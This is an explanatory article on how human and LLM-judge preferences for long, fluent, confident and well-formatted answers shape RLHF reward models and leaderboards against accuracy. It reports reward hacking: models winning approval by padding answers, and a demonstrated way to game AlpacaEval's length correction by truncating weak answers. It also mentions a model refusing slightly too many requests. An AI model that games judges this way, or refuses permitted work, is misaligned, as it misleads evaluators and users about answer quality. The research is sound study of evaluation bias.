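# How rater preferences for confident, long and fluent answers work against accuracy

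## How ratings turn into scores and training signals

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, so developers train the model further to give answers that suit its users. Because no formula measures how good an answer is, they have a person or a second language model compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the best. Developers use these judgments to train the next model, and public websites use them to rank finished ones.

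Approval here means the score, vote or preference a judge gives an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Judges can approve an answer without checking it, and researchers have found that they tend to favour longer, more polished and more confident answers.

Suppose we ask three models, "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" The first answers, "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, the country's largest city and its commercial centre." The second answers, "I think it's Astana, but I'm not certain." The third answers, "I don't know." The capital is Astana, but it was Almaty until 1997, so the first answer sounds reasonable to anyone who vaguely remembers the map.

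The Almaty answer is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The Astana answer contains epistemic markers, phrases that signal certainty or doubt. "I think" and "I'm not certain" are weakeners, or hedges, while "I'm sure" would be a strengthener. The Almaty answer has no marker, so it is a plain statement. "I don't know" is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. The wording can vary. In one test in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain of the right answer.

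### Preference pairs

When a judge chooses between the Almaty answer and the Astana answer, the record of her choice holds the question, the answer she chose and the answer she rejected. This record is called a preference pair. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe their data the same way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as a prompt plus a pair of responses. The record does not include her reasons or whether either answer was true.

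Judges often rank more than two answers at once, because each ranking yields several pairs. Ranking the three Kazakhstan answers gives three pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method many later models followed, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

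During training, the team told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when the criteria conflicted. It asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, because these were what the team really cared about. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Even with screening and instructions, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though the team considered this high for such a complex task.

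Bai and colleagues had their judges mark preferences on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, with no option for a tie. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model was trained only on which answer the judge preferred, not by how much. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct. It only has to be preferred to the other answer. If one answer names Almaty and the other names Shymkent, both are wrong, but the judge's choice between them still makes a valid pair.

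### The reward model

A model produces far too many answers during training for judges to read them all, so developers train a reward model on the preference pairs to predict which answer a judge would prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns a question and an answer into one number, the score.

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

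P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

In an invented example, the Almaty answer scores 2.0, the hedged Astana answer 0.6 and "I don't know" −1.0. The Almaty answer leads the Astana answer by 1.4, so the formula gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%, of being preferred. Its lead over "I don't know" is 3.0, which gives a probability of about 95%. Adding ten points to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 2.0 therefore means only that the answer ranks above one with 0.6, not that it is good in any absolute sense.

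Training works backward from the judges' choices to the scores. The reward model starts with poor scores, and for each pair the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.22 if the judge picks the Almaty answer and 1.62 if the judge picks the Astana answer. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the penalties over the whole dataset. If 80 judges in 100 prefer the Almaty answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 80/20, about 1.4. If the same 80 know that Astana is correct and prefer that answer, the gap is just as large with the sign reversed, because the correct answer affects the scores only through the judges' choices.

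*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the judges used on the examples they saw. Ouyang and colleagues measured how well reward models learn what the judges prefer by splitting their contractors into five groups and training reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the preferences of people in those four groups 72% of the time and of people in the remaining group 70% of the time, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

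### Training on the scores

RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The standard recipe has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers, so that it replies to questions instead of merely continuing the text.
2. They collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them.
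3. The language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for the last step, in which the reward model replaces the human judges.

Left to itself, the algorithm would chase the score wherever it led, including into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. So the team subtracted a penalty for drift:

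reward − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its own answer, p_start is the probability that the model from step 1 gives to the same answer, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that model. An answer that the model from step 1 would almost never have produced needs a much higher score to offset the penalty.

The method greatly increased judges' approval. They preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to answers from GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

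In the Kazakhstan example, a reward model that scores the Almaty answer 2.0 and the Astana answer 0.6 would push the language model towards Almaty. Because the same language model answers every other question, training may also push it towards plain statements in general. If the scores were reversed, training would push it the other way.

Some methods skip a training step but still depend on judges' choices. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, adjusts the language model directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several answers and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest.

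### Language models as judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade or compare answers instead. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the judge usually works from criteria or a rubric covering properties such as correctness, relevance and coherence.

Lambert reproduces the prompt from an early and influential example, and it shows how close the judge's task is to the human rater's. The prompt contains a question and two answers. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to disregard the order and length of the answers, and to explain its comparison briefly before naming a winner or declaring a tie. Accuracy is one item among six. The prompt supplies no correct answer to compare with, so a judge that has no reliable record of Kazakhstan's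 capital is in the same position as a person who has forgotten it.

That prompt comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which checked LLM judges against 58 human experts and thousands of ordinary users. Strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the human experts agreed with one another. This was good evidence that LLM judges can predict human approval, but the study didn't test whether the approved answers were true. The result also doesn't carry over to every model used as a judge, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* points out for small models that people run on their own machines.

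An LLM judge's verdicts can also become preference pairs, and many developers now train on a mix of human and machine judgments. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the proportions for the latest models.

### Leaderboards built from votes

The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website that began collecting votes in spring 2023. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then picks one of four options (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and sees the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues say they chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not hold a large crowd to one grading standard (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of over 3 million votes.

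The site also uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into a ranking, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. The formula lets the site compare models that voters have rarely seen side by side. Suppose model X beats model Y in 80% of votes, odds of 4 to 1, and Y beats Z by the same margin. The formula multiplies these odds, so X should beat Z at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Chiang and colleagues also compute a margin of error for each score, and a model drops a place only when another model's whole range lies above its own.

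The Chatbot Arena paper reports that crowd votes were highly consistent with expert evaluations. This is agreement between judges, which doesn't establish that the answers were accurate. Arena counts a vote on the capital of Kazakhstan the same whether the voter already knew the answer or asked because she didn't.

### Grading against an answer key

The alternative is to fix the right answer in advance. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks (standard tests for models) partly on this basis, separating those that rely on ground truth from those that rely on human preference. With an answer key, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text and checks whether it matches. A common scheme, binary grading, gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The three Kazakhstan answers come out very differently by the two methods, if the judges are the ones imagined above:

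| Answer | Invented reward score | Answer key, binary grading |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, the country's largest city…" | 2.0 | 0 |
| "I think it's Astana, but I'm not certain." | 0.6 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | −1.0 | 0 |

The hedge costs nothing under the key, and the polish of the Almaty answer earns nothing.

Developers can train on correctness as well as test for it. Lambert contrasts ordinary reward models, which estimate how good a whole answer is, with outcome reward models, which estimate whether the answer ends up correct. In mathematics, developers can also build preference pairs automatically by marking a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model directly on whether its answers pass a check. A language model may do some of the marking here too, for instance by extracting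 the final answer from a long reply, so the presence of an LLM judge doesn't show which method is in use. The methods differ in whether the judge has a correct answer to compare with.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written problems, that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but chemists predict that this element is a reactive solid, and it exists only when laboratories make it. A model that gives a better answer is therefore marked wrong.

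An answer key also makes it possible to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model attaches "70% sure" to a hundred answers and about 70 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If 40 are correct, it is overconfident. Measuring calibration requires knowing both how sure the model sounded and how often it was right, so a single answer can't show it, and neither can any number of preference pairs.

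### Approval and being right

For some requests, approval is the only thing to measure. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where it makes no sense to ask which is correct. A question about a capital city does have a correct answer, but developers and websites may collect judgments on it in the same way, and the same formula turns them into scores. When does an answer have to be correct to win approval, rather than just sound correct?

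The conditions under which people judge answers must partly explain why ratings favor fluency over accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data as ground truth, since people make these judgments under particular instructions, with little time, and sometimes without being sure what the question meant. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, add that a single overall score hides why one answer beat another, and that people who rate text for a living look for shortcuts. Raters can see fluency at a glance, but checking a fact means looking it up. A rater who remembers that Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty will reject an answer that names Almaty, however well it reads. A rater who doesn't remember this, and has forty more comparisons to finish, may have only the prose to go on.

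## Preference for longer answers

Length is the easiest property of an answer to judge, since a rater can see it before reading and a program can count it. But a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed, or it may just take longer to read. Length bias is a preference for the longer answer when the extra text adds nothing of value, so showing that raters tend to prefer long answers isn't enough to establish it.

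### Longer answers and higher scores

The simplest way to look for a preference for longer answers is to score several answers to one question with a reward model and measure the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 0 means the two have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means the score rises with length in a straight line.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this with reward models trained on three sets of preference pairs. For the first, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The second, Stack, paired answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. The third, RLCD, used no judges. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the reply written with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counted as rejected.

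The table gives their main measurements. Lengths are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
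| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The first two rows don't match very well. The WebGPT judges only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that followed length closely. To find out why, the team tracked how confident each reward model was about each pair during training. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had learned little from them. The pairs it was confident about were mostly ones that the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher though the judges had chosen the shorter one. The reward model probably amplified the judges' weak preference because length was the easiest pattern to learn.

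### How much of the gain from RLHF was length

After RLHF, the models' answers earned higher reward scores and were also longer. To estimate how much of the increase in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length, in 20-token ranges, and compared scores before and after training within each group.

Suppose, as an invented example, that before training 80 of 100 answers are short and score 1.0, while 20 are long and score 2.0, for an average of 1.2. After training, 20 are short and score 1.1, while 80 are long and score 2.1, for an average of 1.9. The average rose by 0.7, but answers of the same length improved by only 0.1. The shift toward longer answers accounts for the other 0.6, or about 86% of the gain.

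By this method, length explained 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably lower because the answers there were already close to the maximum length before training. The WebGPT figure is less reliable, because few answers after training were as short as the ones before, so few groups had enough of both to compare. The team therefore repeated the training with a drift penalty three times as large, which kept the WebGPT answers much nearer their original length. Length then explained 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 81% on RLCD and 43% on Stack.

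Then they threw the reward model away and trained on length alone. The reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and the score falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. Nothing in the formula depends on what the answer says.

A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, compared answers from the trained models with answers from the model before RLHF. The model trained with ordinary RLHF won 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The model trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64%.

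Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences, though the paper warns that its simulated judges may have a length bias of their own. In a simpler test, the untrained model wrote eight answers and only the longest was kept. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The paper speculates that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to find more to say to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the answers got longer but the win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53%.

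These experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and open preference data from 2021 (WebGPT) and 2023 (Stack and RLCD). The team also tried penalizing length and changing the preference pairs, which usually shortened the answers but often lowered reward somewhat.

### Padded pairs and truncated pairs

Researchers can't tell from a correlation between length and preference whether a judge is rewarding length or what long answers tend to contain. To find out, they have to change the length and hold the content fixed.

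Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length bias with 50 pairs of answers. A language model expanded each short answer, from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to elaborate without adding new facts. Both versions have the same content, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. For example, a judge who picks the longer answer 30 times, the shorter 8 times, and declares 12 ties scores (30 − 8)/50, or +0.44.

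He also built 25 truncated pairs for the opposite case, where the longer answer is more complete and a good judge should choose it. Each pair sets a thorough answer of about 485 words against a copy that a program cut at a sentence boundary to roughly 40% of that length.

The padded and truncated pairs need separate scores. A careful judge who calls a tie on all 50 padded pairs and picks the complete answer in all 25 truncated ones has made no mistakes, but a single length score over all 75 pairs would be 25/75, or +0.33, which would make her look biased. The truncated pairs alone can't distinguish her from a judge who always picks the longer answer, because both get every pair right. It takes both scores to tell whether a judge prefers length or completeness.

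Soumik ran both sets past five language models, using a minimal judging prompt:

| Judge | Padded pairs: preference for the longer answer | Truncated pairs: share in which the judge chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | −0.12 | 1.00 |

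Three of the five judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise version. When one of the two answers was incomplete, all five nearly always recognised the complete one, so even the judges that favoured padding responded to content. Because length bias varied between the judges, Soumik advises people to test the particular judge they plan to use.

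The scores for padded answers call for some caution. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts and −0.04 a margin of two, and Soumik reports no margins of error for them. Claude's preference for concision also depended on the prompt. Its score rose to +0.06 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, and to +0.14 under a longer prompt that combined reasoning with a scoring rubric. Llama's and Gemini Pro's scores stayed well above zero throughout, so the evidence that some judges like padding is stronger than the evidence that one dislikes it.

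In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. That gives a fair measure of preference for length, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer isn't the padded one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and people may pad differently. The tests date from April to June 2025, and newer judges could behave differently.

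Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, found the same preference in models that take recorded speech as input and compare two spoken answers. They converted Chatbot Arena conversations into speech and selected pairs that the original voters had rated as ties, but where one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every model preferred the longer speech by a statistically significant margin. Using tied pairs is a weaker control than padding an answer, because two answers of equal merit can still say different things, but it does hold human approval constant.

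The bias did little harm to the judges' rankings of whole systems. GPT-4o-Audio, for example, ranked the systems almost as the human voters had, with a rank correlation above 0.9. The paper gives two reasons. The bias mattered mostly in close calls, and ties made up only about 20% of the data. It also didn't favour particular systems, so it added errors without consistently raising or lowering any system's rank. The second reason no longer holds when one developer's model writes much longer answers than another's.

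### Comparing answers as if they were the same length

AlpacaEval is a public leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins. The designers at first did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because people had shown a similar preference on the data they examined. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), AI systems could then exploit this preference more than human judges would probably have allowed.

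The researchers changed a model's win rate without any training. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. Telling the same model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fitted the judge's verdicts with a formula close to the Bradley–Terry one:

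P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(quality gap + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + question term)

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as it does with score differences in the Bradley–Terry formula. The quality gap is how much better the model is than the baseline, regardless of length. The length gap is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, divided by s, the typical spread of such gaps. Because extra length stops helping beyond some point, tanh limits the result to between −1 and 1. The weight given to length is φ. The question term allows for a model that may do better on some questions than others.

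After fitting, the team sets the length gap to zero. The length term disappears, and the average of what remains is the length-controlled win rate:

100 × average of logistic(quality gap + question term)

In a hypothetical example, a model has a quality gap of −0.4, making it slightly worse than the baseline. Length has a weight of 1, the question term is zero, and the model's answer is shorter by one typical spread. Since tanh(−1) is −0.76, the sum is −1.16, and the predicted win rate is 24%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the shorter answer lowers the model's predicted win rate by 16 points.

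Adjusting for length raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places on the leaderboard. The biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some of them had gained from writing longer answers.

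The correction also took most of the profit out of asking for longer answers, though not all of it:

| Win rate | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

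A naive version of this method would be easy to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the strong ones that were about as long as the baseline's. Nearly all the short answers would lose, the regression would attribute those losses to length, and the corrected score would assume that the answers would have done well at full length. When the team did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They partly fixed the problem by penalizing large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first and only the remainder to length. That lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected win rate.

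Across 38 models, the correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may also attend to surface features more than to facts. So the higher correlation is evidence only that the corrected judge predicts human votes better.

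The truncated pairs bring out a more basic problem, which is that the regression can't separate padding from completeness. If a model's longer answers win because they cover something its shorter ones omit, φ absorbs that advantage and the correction removes it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were the same length. That seems reasonable for a leaderboard that developers are trying to climb, but less so for questions that need long answers.

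### Longer explanations and readers' trust

Most of the evidence so far concerns models acting as judges. Do people also take length as a sign that an answer is right?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, from an academic benchmark, and the rest were short trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

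In the experiment on length, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words with the answer and the model's confidence. The team also varied how confident the explanations sounded, and balanced the combinations so that different people saw the same question with explanations of different lengths. The answer to each question was the same at every length, so length couldn't affect whether it was right.

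People were more confident in the answers with longer explanations. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. A Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. It was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against the bare sentence. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that an effect exists, but the effect can still be small.

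Reading up to a hundred more words made participants trust the answers more, but they were no better at telling which were wrong. The team measured this ability as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the data favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong considerably better, at about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

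People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at spotting errors on that topic. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The participants were non-experts answering questions chosen to be hard for them, and they were not allowed to look up the trivia answers. Their situation resembles that of a rater who is short of time, but not that of a specialist reviewing work in her own field. Steyvers and colleagues also cite a similar finding among people who should be better judges. In a 2023 experiment on peer review by Goldberg and colleagues, readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the content was the same.

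Direct evidence on how much people today prefer a padded answer to a plain one is weaker than the evidence for models. None of these studies quite measures length bias in human approval. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an answer was to be right, not which of two answers they preferred. The WebGPT choices record preferences, but the answers differed in content as well as length, and people leaned only slightly towards the longer one. Soumik showed his padded pairs only to language models.

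### What length has to do with accuracy

A longer answer is more likely to contain an error when the extra length comes from new claims, because each one could be wrong. Padding that repeats a point in other words wastes the reader's time but doesn't make the answer less accurate.

Suppose each claim in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that the whole answer is free of errors is then 77% with 5 claims and 36% with 20, and an answer with 20 claims contains one false claim on average. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model gets most claims right on subjects it has learned well and many wrong on others, so this calculation probably overstates how fast the chance of an error-free answer falls with length. But a reward for length encourages the model to keep adding claims after it has run out of reliable ones.

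Longer answers are also harder to check. Suppose an answer contains one false claim and a rater has time to check three claims. She will find the error if the answer makes only three claims, but if it makes fifteen and she picks three at random, she has a one in five chance of finding it. The extra claims can mislead her even when they are true. In "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, the country's largest city and its commercial centre", the second half is true. A rater who checks only that part will be reassured about a sentence whose main claim is wrong.

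Length bias also works against admissions of ignorance, which are nearly always short. Under the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used, with a target of 156 tokens, a confident 156-token essay that wrongly calls Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan would score 1. "I don't know", at about four tokens, would score about 0.03. The correct answer, "Astana", would score no higher.

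## Preference for fluent and well-formatted answers

Two answers of the same length can still read very differently, and people often lump three of the differences together as "style".

- **Ease of reading** is how little effort a text takes to follow. "Astana is the capital" is easier than "The seat of government is situated at Astana", though both make the same claim.
- **Sophisticated wording** is the learned vocabulary and complicated syntax of the second sentence. It usually makes a text harder to read.
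- **Visible formatting** is the layout: headings, bulleted lists, bold type and emoji. Chatbots produce most of it with markdown, a simple code of asterisks and hash signs that the chat window turns into layout.

Psychologists have found that text seems truer when it is easier to read, but the judges Hosking and colleagues studied gave higher quality ratings to answers with more complex wording.

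### Easy reading and judgments of truth

Psychologists call ease of processing "fluency", and they can vary it without changing a statement's content. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the difference must have come from how easily the students read it.

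Printing statements in easy-to-read colours has only a small effect on how true they seem. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) puts it at d = 0.13, where d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In a random pair of judgments, one of an easy-to-read statement and one of a hard-to-read statement, the easy one would be judged truer about 54% of the time, against 50% if colour made no difference. The paper cites a similar figure, 0.12, from a 2006 experiment by Parks and Toth, who varied the print. Repetition has a larger effect. A meta-analysis of 70 studies found d = 0.49 for statements people had encountered before, or about 64% on the same measure.

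*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* notes that several other studies have found the colour effect. It also describes the hypothesis that people respond more to a surprising switch from several hard statements to an easy one than to ease itself. If that is right, a rater who reads a laboured answer next to a smooth one may be especially likely to believe the smooth one.

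Those experiments varied the colour of sentences about cities, but chatbot answers all appear in the same type. Any difference in how easy the answers are to read must come from their wording and layout, which the experiments did not vary. The experiments therefore support only a modest claim, that ease of reading can slightly affect a judgment of truth when the reader has little other information.

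People may also be able to unlearn the habit of treating fluency as a sign of truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that the habit forms because the two have tended to go together in people's experience. In one of its three experiments, participants' judgments reversed after a learning phase changed the relationship between fluency and truth. In another, the reversal carried over from colour contrast to repeated statements. Silva and colleagues found the habit harder to reverse when people learned from repetition than from colour.

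On this account, trusting a fluent sentence is reasonable as long as people who write clearly about a subject usually know it. Language models weaken that connection because they can write equally fluently about things they have learned well and things they have not. Chatbot users could in principle adjust, as the participants did, but the participants had a learning phase, and users who never check the answers have no equivalent.

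### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena offers a much larger body of evidence about layout, because voters there see formatted answers and choose between them. In August 2024 the site's founders tried to work out how much of each model's score came from style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measurements to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength gap + γ₁ × length gap + γ₂ × list gap + γ₃ × heading gap + γ₄ × bold gap)

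The strength gap is the difference between the two models' scores, as before. Each of the other gaps is a difference divided by a total. For length it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a gap of 0.33) and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then rescaled the gaps so that the weights, γ, could be compared. Fitting the scores and weights together gives each model a score with style held equal and each element of style its own weight.

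LMArena's April 2025 update, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and the answer's tone. The table lists the weights from both posts.

| | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | April 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | not included | −0.004 |

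These numbers work like score gaps. If two models are equally strong and one answer leads by one unit of rescaled length, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. A one-unit lead in lists raises it to about 51%. The estimated effect of lists was much larger before LMSYS included length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Emoji had no effect once the other features were in the formula.

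Formatting still moved particular models a long way. Ranks below are for the overall leaderboard in August 2024:

| | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small weights can move a model several places because scores on the leaderboard were close, with five models tied for sixth before the correction. The formatting-only column also overstates the effect of formatting, because its formula omits length and so attributes some of the effect of longer answers to lists.

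GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on ChatBotArena, and its style was only part of the reason. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Those refusals gave voters a reason other than formatting to prefer GPT-4o-mini.

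LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis is observational. Like the AlpacaEval correction, it may remove credit for the real merits of longer answers, such as showing the reasoning behind a result, along with credit for padding. The corrected ranking is also still based only on votes.

The results for tone were similar. A language model sorted the answers by tone, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. However, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena suggests is probably because some users ask to be insulted for fun. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect which models write in a positive tone and how long their answers are. In the full regression, the weights ranged only from −0.043 for a negative tone to +0.029 for a very positive one, about the size of the formatting effects.

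The post's sample answers show that tone has little to do with accuracy. An answer labelled "very negative" correctly states that nobody ever carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. An answer labelled "negative" lectures the user on a riddle about Sally and her brothers, then gives Sally seven sisters when she has one.

Arena has kept the method but changed how it applies it. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers that draw on web searches, and returned the leaderboard for those answers to the plain formula while it studied the effects. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of battle that interrupts an ordinary chat, and found that voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases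 by adding a term for each to the formula.

### Formatting in reward models and LLM judges

The Arena figures come from whatever answers the models happened to give, whereas a controlled test changes the answers on purpose. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. However, the language models of 2023 were much weaker judges than today's, and the test concerned grammar and length rather than headings or bold type.

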